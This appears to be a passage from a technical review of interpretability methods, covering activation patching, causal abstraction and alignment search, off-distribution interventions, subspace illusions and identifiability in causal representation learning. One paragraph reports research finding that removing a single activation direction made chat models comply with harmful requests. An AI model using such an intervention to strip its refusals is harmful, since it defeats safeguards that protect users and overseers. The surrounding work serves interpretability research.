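Patching can test whether an activation is enough to produce a behaviour or whether the behaviour depends on it. An input that carries no information about the subject's number helps separate these two questions. One example is "The sheep near the clerks", since "sheep" can be singular or plural.

To test for sufficiency, the researcher runs the "sheep" sentence, patches in an activation from the "farmers" sentence, and checks whether this restores the strong preference for "know". To test for necessity, she runs the "farmers" sentence, patches in an activation from the "sheep" sentence, and checks whether this disrupts the preference. The two tests disagree when several components carry the information:

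| How two components combine | Restore one | Disrupt one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | Behaviour returns | Nothing changes |
| Both are needed | Nothing changes | Behaviour is lost |

Restoring components one at a time therefore misses those that work together, just as single ablations miss redundant ones. Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the run. A head that passes on the subject's number may be sufficient only because all the later components are still intact and can use it.

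Swapping singular for plural both removes the evidence for "knows" and supplies evidence for "know". If two routes each contribute −1.5 to the score and +1.5 after a swap, swapping one leaves the score at 0, which favors neither verb. This effect is real, but a patch that changed a single route only halfway could also produce it.

Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that adding one direction to chat models' activations made them refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. Like any intervention, this leaves open whether the models have other refusal mechanisms and whether the result holds for new ways of getting around refusal.

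### Causal abstraction and alignment search

Patching an activation can show that it matters, but not that the model follows a particular procedure. Causal abstraction tests whether it does. The researcher writes the procedure as a small algorithm with named variables, then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing its supposed counterpart in the network. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues compare networks to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact but people want to reason about a few large-scale ones.

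For agreement, the algorithm might find the subject, store its number in a variable N, and choose the verb from N. If the base is "The farmer near the clerks" and the source is "The clerks near the farmer", running the algorithm on the base with N set to its value from the source gives "know". An interchange intervention makes the corresponding swap in the network by copying the part of the source's activation that is thought to hold N into the network's run on the base. If the network implements this algorithm, it should also give "know". An algorithm that used the nearest noun would give "knows" after the same swap, so this pair of sentences distinguishes the two hypotheses.

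Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. An algorithm is a full causal abstraction of the network if there is a map τ from network states to algorithm states such that the two always agree:

τ(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

In practice, researchers test only a sample of interventions. They also need to know what IIA to expect by chance. If the base and source have the same subject number in half of the pairs, a swap that does nothing gets all of those pairs right, for an IIA of 50%. An IIA of 75% can therefore mean that the swap worked in only half of the pairs with different subject numbers.

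This test requires the researcher to know which part of the activation corresponds to N. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. For a chosen layer, position and number of dimensions k, the search works like this:

1. Start with a random rotation W of the activation space.
2. Take a base and a source, and rotate both activations.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
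4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's answer.
5. Adjust W to make that answer more likely, leaving the network's weights alone, and repeat with new pairs.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the search.

With D as the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the swap is

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_base + D W h_source]

and the search minimises the average of −log p(algorithm's answer | ĥ). The labels are answers to interventions, which is the main difference from a probe. A direction that predicts number but has no effect on the verb gets no credit.

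In the two-unit layer from the beginning, the second unit minus the first was +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, so the search should find the direction (−1, 1). With the singular activation (3, 4) as the base and the plural activation (6, 5) as the source, swapping along this direction turns the base into (4, 3), a natural plural activation. Swapping only unit 1 gives (6, 4). The difference is now −2, so a later layer would treat this as plural, but the two-unit layer never produces (6, 4) by itself. With another plural activation, (2, 1), as the source, swapping unit 1 gives (2, 4), which still counts as singular.

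### States that the network never enters

Grant and colleagues proved that problems like this are hard to avoid when researchers swap individual units. Suppose the natural activations of two units for some class fill a circle of radius r. One natural activation is r to the right of the centre, and another is r above it. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Some swap will produce an activation outside the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the units' axes.

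They then measured the divergence for three common methods: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. In each case, the changed activations were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't make earlier findings wrong.

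Neuroscientists have had the same worry about electrodes. Even a weak current makes many neurons near the tip fire together, whatever they normally do. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) argues that such results are difficult to interpret. Because the activity of neurons is correlated, a population normally produces only a small part of the patterns it could form. A perturbation that creates other patterns may show how the system reacts to something it never encounters. The paper recommends perturbing activity within its natural patterns where possible, which requires recording those patterns first.

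Patrick Sadtler and colleagues (2014) found evidence that these limits are real by having monkeys move a cursor with the activity of neurons in motor cortex. When the team changed which patterns of activity moved the cursor, the monkeys learned within hours if the new patterns lay inside the usual range, but had much more difficulty if they lay outside it. Such experiments are easier in artificial networks, where researchers can record as many natural activations as they like and set a new one exactly.

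A small circuit by Grant and colleagues shows how a successful intervention can mislead. Plural and singular stand in here for their two classes. Four units h₁ to h₄ feed three later units, and the model answers "plural" if the sum of those three is above zero:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Each class has two natural activations, and the mean difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

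| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plural, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Plural, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Singular, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singular, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singular, first kind, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Singular, second kind, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

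Adding the mean difference changes the answer to "plural" in both cases. But in the first case it does so through u₃, which no natural activation turns on. Anyone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the model's normal way of recognising plurals.

The change can also have effects that don't appear on the tested inputs. In an extended version, a signal from the context can make the model choose a third class. With natural activations, this happens once the signal passes 1.25, but after steering the threshold is 0.75. Between those values, steering causes an error that wouldn't appear in tests with weaker signals.

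Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer has weights W and a change v to the activation h satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v cannot affect anything later through W. Whether other changes matter depends on the claim. The units through which an intervention works matter for a claim about the mechanism, but may not matter for a claim only that the intervention can flip the answer.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a changed activation onto the region between the natural ones. In the example, this moves both steered activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0 and the answer returns to "singular". They take this as confirmation that the flip came from leaving the natural range, but the example doesn't quite support that. The new point is halfway between the two natural plural activations, yet the circuit doesn't recognise it as plural, so an average of natural states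 can be unnatural. The projection also cancelled the flip in the second case, which had gone through an ordinary unit.

Their other remedy adds a penalty to DAS for moving ĥ away from the average natural activation with the intended values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they trained one search on behaviour alone and another on a version of the penalty alone:

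| Training objective | Divergence | IIA on held-out classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Closeness to natural activations | 0.007 | 0.999 |

The two have almost the same IIA, though their divergence differs more than fourfold, so a high IIA doesn't guarantee that the swapped states are natural. But when the team moved an alignment to classes with different spacing, divergence explained 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes across 30 runs, and higher divergence went with lower IIA. That result comes from a small artificial task, and the penalty relies on averages, which can be a poor target, as the four-unit circuit shows. Grant and colleagues say that less divergence lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

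### The subspace-patching illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that DAS can find a direction that controls the output even though the network doesn't use it for the concept. Three units are enough to see how. Let s be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and suppose that

h₁ = s, h₂ = 0, h₃ = s

output = 2h₂ + h₃

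The later layer ignores h₁. It responds to h₂, but h₂ is the same for every input, so only h₃ normally carries the subject's number to the output. A singular base has the activation (−1, 0, −1) and the output −1. Swapping it with a plural source along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 1, −1). The output becomes +1, as it would for a plural subject, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The swap uses the difference in h₁, which the later layer ignores, to change h₂, which it responds to. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output.

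Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. It lay inside a feed-forward step, where 3,072 units are mapped to a vector of 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers. When they removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. They argued that such directions are likely to be common, and recommended checking any subspace against other evidence about the mechanism.

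Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024, accepting the arithmetic of the examples but disputing what it implies. They showed that explanations most people would consider good can also count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition, so the test would reject some subspaces that the network does use. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the search.

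Part of this reply seems right. A direction that includes dimensions the next layer doesn't use isn't suspicious by itself, because a concept often leaves traces in unused units, and the difference between the plural and singular means will include those traces. The problem in the three-unit example is that h₂, the part the network does use, never varies with number in ordinary use. Researchers can check for this by recording the effective part of a subspace on unmodified sentences. Grant and colleagues make the related point that any change along a normally constant direction is a divergence from the natural distribution. In this example, h₂ is 0 for every natural input and 1 after the swap.

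The check is less decisive in a large model, where few directions are constant. A direction might vary slightly with number and still have most of its effect at values that ordinary sentences never produce. The dispute doesn't settle how much natural variation is enough.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS rotates the activations, so it assumes that each variable occupies its own linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such restriction, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network that performs the task. The proof covers interventions that use values produced by real inputs, and it needs these assumptions:

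- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation in any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

A map that can rearrange the activation space in any reversible way can work much like a lookup table. Each activation belongs to one input, so the map can compute what N should be for that input and put the result in its own coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can send the new combination to any activation that produces the required answer. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only needs to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer.

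An existence proof doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from a limited sample, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. In their first task, a network must decide whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄. They trained a small network to do this almost perfectly and tested it against an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the variables are easiest to find early in the network. With flexible nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

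They also tested Pythia language models on the task of naming the recipient, using an algorithm whose variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million parameters. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights. Oddly, it was somewhat worse for the two smallest models after training. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

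The exception was an algorithm that copies x₁ and then computes the answer from it, for which IIA stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't flexible enough, since x₁ did seem to be present in the activations. So the maps people actually train can't match every algorithm, but we can infer little about the network from this limitation of the maps.

When the maps are restricted to rotations, the test can again largely distinguish models that have learned the task from those that have not. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear alignment improved roughly as the model learned the task, and was nearly perfect only in the trained model. The most flexible map reached nearly 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from the start, although the model began to do the task only around training step 3,000. Less flexible nonlinear maps fell in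 between and reached perfect alignment during training. The complexity of the map needed for a good alignment may therefore be more informative than the best IIA.

A search restricted to rotations can miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, as in the unit whose response to number reversed in questions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and compare this with the unresolved argument over how powerful a probe should be. A practical answer is to run the same search on networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for other methods. Linear maps need this check too, since earlier studies sometimes found above-chance results for random networks. Linear maps are also subject to the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, which can arise with a single direction.

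### Comparing methods on causal variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025), by Aaron Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, compares ways of finding causal variables in several language models. One of these variables is the carry in two-digit addition. The right answer to 22 + 15 is 37, but if we take the carry from a sum such as 27 + 15, the algorithm gives 47. A method does well if replacing the part of the activation it identifies with the same part from the model's run on 27 + 15 makes the model answer 47. This is a demanding test, because merely disrupting the activation is unlikely to produce 47.

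DAS performed best overall, and directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary units. DAS had an advantage because it trains on interventions like those in the test, whereas an autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations alone. The result is still evidence against the idea that an autoencoder's dictionary already contains the variables a model uses, since the benchmark let researchers choose the most useful directions from that dictionary.

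In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which used the same benchmark, one team used low-dimensional and nonlinear maps to improve on the earlier results for causal variables. The maps may have found variables that a rotation misses, but they may also have supplied some of the computation themselves, as Sutter and colleagues' maps did. Scores on trained models can't distinguish these explanations, but testing the same maps on randomly initialised models would show how much of the gain depends on having a trained network.

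## When hidden variables can be recovered from data

Sutter and colleagues' most flexible maps could match almost any algorithm because they could rearrange the activations in any reversible way. Researchers who look for concepts in the data without starting from an algorithm or labels face the same problem. Causal representation learning studies what else they need to observe or assume so that only one answer fits the data.

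In the usual setup, a list of hidden variables c = (c₁, c₂, …) produces each observation x through an unknown function g, called the mixing:

x = g(c)

The aim is to invert g and recover c from x. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives the example of a cell in which x is the activity of many genes and c is the state of a few biological processes that drive them. For a language model, c might include the sentiment and formality of a text, and x might be the text or the activations the model computes from it. The theory usually assumes that different values of c never give the same x, since otherwise no method could tell them apart. Many of the theorems also require continuous variables. Grammatical number has only two values, so the examples here mostly use sentiment (c₁) and formality (c₂).

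### Why reconstruction can't settle the answer

An autoencoder has an encoder r that turns x into a few coordinates and a decoder q that turns them back into x. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Joshi and colleagues point out that we can take any invertible map m, add it to the encoder and undo it in the decoder:

q(m⁻¹(m(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

The new autoencoder reconstructs every text exactly as well as the original, so more data can't help us choose between them. But their coordinates differ. If the original's coordinates are sentiment and formality, (c₁, c₂), the new one's might be (c₁ + c₂, c₁ − c₂). Raising the first coordinate by 1 then changes only sentiment in the original, but changes sentiment and formality by ½ each in the new one.

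An old way to choose between them is independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for coordinates that are statistically independent. If g is linear, the hidden variables are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian, ICA recovers the variables up to their order, scale and sign. It fails with more than one Gaussian because two independent Gaussians with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Neuroscientists have long used ICA on brain recordings.

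Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that independence isn't enough when g can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, restate the theorem. For any random vector x with a density, there is a transformation z of x whose coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and whose first coordinate depends only on x₁. The proof builds it one coordinate at a time:

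zᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ, given x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose x is a person's height and weight. Then z₁ is the person's height percentile, and z₂ is their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. These are independent, because people of any given height are spread evenly over the weight percentiles for that height. But we could also have started with weight and then taken height percentiles among people of the same weight. That gives a different pair of independent coordinates. Both pairs keep all the information in x, and independence gives us no reason to prefer either. Any observed variable could therefore count as one of the hidden ones, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. Ruling out Gaussians doesn't help here, because we can reshape each coordinate separately to have any continuous distribution.

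Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, the goal of giving each hidden variable its own coordinate. Suppose there are at least two hidden variables, and they are independent and have a density. Then infinitely many invertible maps f leave the distribution of c exactly as it was, even though every coordinate of f(c) depends on every coordinate of c. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂cⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere. For two Gaussians with equal variance, a 45-degree rotation does this:

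f(c) = ((c₁ + c₂)/√2, (c₁ − c₂)/√2)

For other distributions, we can convert each variable to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. If f is this combined transformation, the observations x are the same whether c produces them through g or f(c) produces them through g ∘ f⁻¹. A method that uses only x must return the same answer in both cases, so it mixes up the hidden variables in at least one of them.

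The proof covers only independent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right solution, but it is hard to know when this has happened. Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known hidden variables, using six methods designed to disentangle them. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

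### What each ambiguity allows

A theorem about recovery has to say which maps m between the true and learned variables remain possible. Moran and Aragam define them as the maps for which g ∘ m⁻¹ is still an allowed mixing and m(c) still has an allowed distribution. Each added assumption about g or c can therefore rule out some of them. The common cases, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Learned coordinates | Interpretation | Intervention |
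| --- | --- | --- |
| Any invertible map of c | The information is present, but a probe may need to be very flexible to read it | Only swapping all the coordinates together is safe |
| An invertible linear map of c | Linear probes work equally well in every solution, but single coordinates have no fixed meaning | Each concept has a direction, but finding it takes labels |
| Groups of concepts, mixed only within each group | A block of coordinates belongs to a group of concepts | Swapping a block leaves other groups alone |
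| c reordered, with each variable reshaped separately | Each coordinate follows one concept | Changing one coordinate changes one concept, but equal steps may have unequal effects |
| c reordered and rescaled | As above, with distances preserved up to a scale | Equal steps change the concept by equal amounts |

Moran and Aragam count the last two rows as disentangled. Even in those cases, no theorem establishes what each recovered coordinate represents. Principal components, for example, are well defined but often have no recognizable meaning. To learn that a coordinate represents formality, someone has to compare it with labelled texts or see what happens when it changes.

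### Scoring a recovery

When researchers know the true variables, as in simulated data, they can score how well a method recovered them. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they take the absolute correlation between every true variable and every learned coordinate, pair variables with coordinates one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and average over the pairs. A score of 1 with ordinary correlation means perfect recovery up to order and scale. Rank correlation also allows a score of 1 when a coordinate is an unevenly stretched version of its true variable, as long as it always rises or always falls as the variable increases.

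Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams (2018) proposed three separate scores. They trained a model to predict each true variable from all the learned coordinates and recorded how important each coordinate was to each prediction.

- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for only one variable. For one coordinate, divide its importances by their sum to get p₁, p₂, …, and compute 1 + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where the base of the logarithm is the number of true variables. The overall score averages this over the coordinates, giving more weight to the important ones.
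- Completeness is high if each variable depends on only one coordinate. The formula is the same, but applied to one variable's importances across the coordinates, with the number of coordinates as the base.
- Informativeness is how accurately the coordinates predict the variables, however the information is spread among them.

Suppose two coordinates hold equally useful noisy copies of sentiment and a third holds formality. Disentanglement is 1 because no coordinate mixes concepts, but completeness for sentiment is only 0.37. After the 45-degree rotation of two independent variables with equal variance, a linear predictor recovers both variables exactly, so informativeness is perfect, but disentanglement and completeness are both 0. MCC is 0.71 even though the variables aren't separated at all, because each rotated coordinate has an absolute correlation of 1/√2 with each true variable.

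### An observed variable that changes the distributions

The theorem of 1999 applies when all the observations come independently from one distribution. We can often do better if we also observe an auxiliary variable u that affects the distribution of the hidden variables, such as the genre of a text or the time of a recording. The hidden variables then have to be independent given u:

p(c | u) = p₁(c₁ | u) × p₂(c₂ | u) × …

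Suppose sentiment and formality are independent Gaussians, both with variance 1 in news articles. In reviews, sentiment has variance 4 and formality still has variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives independent coordinates for the news articles, but for the reviews the coordinates have a correlation of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The only rotations that give uncorrelated coordinates in both genres are those that reorder the true axes or flip their signs. If both variances were 4 in reviews, the 45-degree rotation would also give uncorrelated coordinates in both genres, so knowing the genre wouldn't help identify the true axes. The variable u, which is the genre here, therefore has to affect the hidden variables differently.

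*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) builds this idea into the identifiable variational autoencoder. An ordinary variational autoencoder learns an encoder and a decoder while keeping its coordinates close to a fixed distribution, usually independent Gaussians with equal variance. With that distribution, any rotation of the coordinates fits equally well. The identifiable version lets the distribution depend on u. According to Moran and Aragam, this recovers c up to a linear map, or, if u affects the distributions in richer ways, up to reordering the coordinates and reshaping each one separately.

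The guarantee applies to the model and doesn't ensure that training will recover the hidden variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that training can get stuck in a poor solution, and that the approximations in variational autoencoders may leave some error even with unlimited data.

Their review also describes time-contrastive learning, which uses position in a recording as u. Researchers cut the recording into segments and train a network to tell which segment each moment came from. Doing this well requires learning how the distributions of the hidden variables differ between segments. The theory shows that the features the network feeds to its classifier contain the hidden variables, up to a linear map and a fixed reshaping of each variable, even though the network is trained only to identify segments.

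An interpretability researcher may not need to recover everything in c. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim to recover only chosen concepts. They use a general dataset, such as all reviews, and filtered datasets, such as mostly positive or mostly formal reviews. Under mild assumptions, they need n + 2 such datasets, or environments, for n concepts, whereas most earlier guarantees need about as many as there are hidden dimensions. The result determines each chosen concept's value up to shifting and rescaling, and leaves everything else undetermined.

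The hidden space as a whole can be recovered only up to an invertible linear transformation. If a concept's value is the dot product of a direction with the hidden vector, we can multiply the vector by any invertible matrix and adjust the direction to compensate. This changes the vector's coordinates but leaves the concept's value the same.

### Interventions on single variables

Hidden variables often affect one another. Bad news might make a writer more formal, for instance. We then want to know which variable causes which, as well as what the variables are. Their joint distribution can't tell us, because we can always factor it in either order:

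p(c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁) = p(c₂) × p(c₁ | c₂)

Researchers can use interventions to recover hidden variables. For example, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off one gene in some cells but not others, then measure the activity of many genes in both groups. If each experiment changes a single hidden variable, comparing the groups reveals a good deal about that variable, even when nobody knows in advance which one the experiment changes.

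The face and heartbeat example shows how. Channel 1 records x₁ = s + d and channel 2 records x₂ = d, where the face signal s and the heartbeat d are independent with variance 1. An experimenter now reduces the variance of s to ¼ and leaves d alone. The table gives the entries of the inverse covariance matrix of the two channels:

| | x₁, x₁ | x₁, x₂ | x₂, x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1 | −1 | 2 |
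| After | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| Change | 3 | −3 | 3 |

The bottom row is 3 times the products 1 × 1, 1 × (−1) and (−1) × (−1). The numbers 1 and −1 are the weights of the best decoder for s, so we have found those weights, up to scale, without labelling any trials. If the experiment had also reduced the variance of the heartbeat to ¼, the changes would have been 3, −3 and 6, which no single set of weights produces.

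For linear g, Chandler Squires and colleagues (2023) used this pattern to recover the causal graph, the diagram of which hidden variables affect which. The pattern appears for variables that have no causes among the other hidden variables, so their method finds those first and then works down the graph. It needs a perfect intervention on every hidden variable, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. They proved that the graph can't be recovered in general with fewer than one intervention per variable. Simon Buchholz and colleagues (2023) extended the result to nonlinear g when the hidden variables are Gaussian and affect each other linearly. They also recovered the variables, except for their order and a separate reshaping of each. For variables without those restrictions, the theorems that Moran and Aragam review require at least two perfect interventions on each.

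Softer interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them, reveal less. By themselves, they show which variables lie upstream of which, but not every direct link. To identify the graph, Jiaqi Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore also had to assume that it is sparse.

For text, the hard part is intervening on only one variable. Rewriting a polite complaint as a rude one probably changes its sentiment as well as its formality, and if it does, a theorem about single-variable interventions doesn't apply.

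### Pairs in which few variables change

Pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown ways are easier to collect. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to recover concepts from the difference between the two texts' activations. The method assumes that activations encode concepts linearly, so a change δ in the concepts moves the activation by Aδ for some matrix A. It looks for axes that describe these differences exactly with as few nonzero coordinates as possible.

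Take the true axes for sentiment and formality, and the same axes rotated by 45 degrees:

| Change in (sentiment, formality) | On the rotated axes | Active, true axes | Active, rotated axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | (1.41, −1.41) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 2) | (3.54, 0.71) | 2 | 2 |

If every pair changes only one concept, as in the first two rows, the true axes need one active coordinate per pair and the rotated axes need two, so sparsity selects the true axes. If both concepts always change, by independent and continuously varying amounts, every pair looks like the third row. Both sets of axes then need two active coordinates per pair, so counting active coordinates can't distinguish the true axes from the rotated ones.

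A mixture of the two cases is enough as long as each concept sometimes changes without the other. Suppose instead that sentiment sometimes changes alone, but formality changes only when sentiment does. We can then replace the formality axis (0, 1) with (1, 1) and describe every pair with as few coordinates as before. A change of (3, 2) becomes 1 step along the sentiment axis and 2 along the new one. The second coordinate still measures formality correctly, but steering along the new axis to make a text more formal also makes it more positive. The sentiment axis still changes only sentiment, but its coordinate now measures sentiment minus formality.

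The condition is less strict when there are more concepts. With three concepts, every pair in the data can differ in two of them, as long as each concept stays fixed in some pairs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that this variety, combined with a sparsity requirement, is enough to recover the concepts up to order and scale. Without the sparsity requirement, they recover the concepts up to a linear map. The proof also requires that the number of varying concepts not exceed the number of dimensions in the activation, and that the changes vary continuously in size, which excludes grammatical number.

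In practice, training usually penalises the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, because a count of nonzero coordinates has no useful gradient. The sum can favour one set of axes even when the count is the same for both. Suppose both concepts always change, each independently by an amount spread evenly between −1 and 1. The sum averages 1 on the true axes and about 0.94 on the rotated ones, so the penalty favours the wrong axes. Every training run could then find the same wrong axes, so agreement between runs wouldn't show that the axes are correct.

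Pairs can also help recover hidden variables without a sparsity penalty. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied pairs made by altering an image, for example by changing its colours while keeping the object. A method that extracts what the two versions share can recover the unchanged variables as a block, but it doesn't separate the variables within that block.

### Sparse mechanisms over time

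Time can supply the missing evidence if each hidden variable depends on only a few variables from the moment before. Suppose that

c₁(t) = 0.9c₁(t − 1) + noise

c₂(t) = 0.5c₂(t − 1) + noise

Each variable depends only on its own past, so there are two links. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, and the first new coordinate becomes

u₁(t) = 0.7u₁(t − 1) + 0.2u₂(t − 1) + noise

The second rotated coordinate also depends on the past of both, which makes four links. A search for the sparsest description therefore selects the original variables. If both coefficients were 0.9, each rotated coordinate would also depend only on its own past, and with Gaussian noise of equal variance the two descriptions would be indistinguishable. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that variables that each depend only on their own past can still be recovered if the noise is non-Gaussian or the dependence on the past is nonlinear.

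Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) proved that hidden variables can be recovered, up to their order and a separate transformation of each one, if the graph of links between them over time is sparse and the links differ enough from variable to variable. If two variables influence and respond to the same things, sparsity doesn't help separate them. The sparsity assumption can also be false, in which case the sparsest description may not be the true one.

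A related approach assumes that only a few of the hidden mechanisms change between experiments. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies this assumption to perturbations of cells.

### Hidden variables in brain recordings

Neuroscientists use some of the same theory to find a few hidden variables behind the activity of many neurons. Ding Zhou and Xue-Xin Wei's pi-VAE (2020) adapts the identifiable variational autoencoder to spike counts. Its auxiliary variable is something the experimenter recorded, such as the direction in which a monkey reached or a rat's position on a track. CEBRA, by Steffen Schneider, Jin Hwa Lee and Mackenzie Mathis (2023), uses contrastive learning instead. It trains a network to give similar coordinates to moments with similar behaviour and different coordinates to other moments. It can also use closeness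 in time alone, without behavioural data.

Using behaviour as the auxiliary variable makes some findings less surprising. If a method uses a rat's position to shape the hidden variables, and those variables form a neat map of the track, the map is partly a result of the method. Running the method again with shuffled positions, or with time alone, helps to show how much of the map comes from the neurons.

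Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a larger test with magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head. Researchers trained a form of nonlinear ICA, without labels, on 306 signals from each of 652 people. They then used the learned features to predict whether 24 participants in a smaller study were meditating or doing a control task. The features gave substantially better accuracy than linear ICA, principal components or a classifier trained only on the labelled data. But features can help with classification without matching the brain's hidden variables one to one.

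Nobody knows the true variables behind a brain recording, so researchers can't compute MCC against them. They can instead fit the model several times, or to several animals, and check whether the results agree up to the ambiguity the theorem allows. Schneider and colleagues found that CEBRA's coordinates for different rats matched closely after a linear map. Poor agreement would count against the recovery, though either failed training or a false assumption could cause it. Good agreement is weaker evidence, because models that share a false assumption can recover the same wrong variables.

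## Recovering concepts from language-model activations

Researchers can compare language models in a similar way, by training two from different random initial weights and checking whether their activations agree up to some ambiguity. Theory gives a reason to expect agreement, because if two models make exactly the same predictions, then under fairly general conditions their final-layer activations differ only by a linear map.

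### Models that make the same predictions

A language model computes its predictions from the final-layer activation f(x) for a context x. It has a fixed vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, and the probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

with the sum running over all tokens y′. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every context. If we compare a token y with a reference token y₀, the denominators cancel, and

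f(x) · [g(y) − g(y₀)] = log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f′(x) · [g′(y) − g′(y₀)]

If y is "know" and y₀ is "knows", for instance, the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities must be the same in both models. Each choice of y gives one such equation. If the activation has d units and we can find d tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, we can solve the equations to get f(x) = M f′(x), where the matrix M is the same for every context. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved this in 2021 for a family of models that includes language models.

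If a linear probe can read grammatical number from one model's final layer, an equally accurate probe can read it from the other's. But M can mix the units and stretch the space, so individual units in the two models needn't correspond, and the angle between two concept directions can differ. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues (2024) dropped the requirement for d independent tokens and asked which linear properties the models must still share. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have a given property of this kind or none do.

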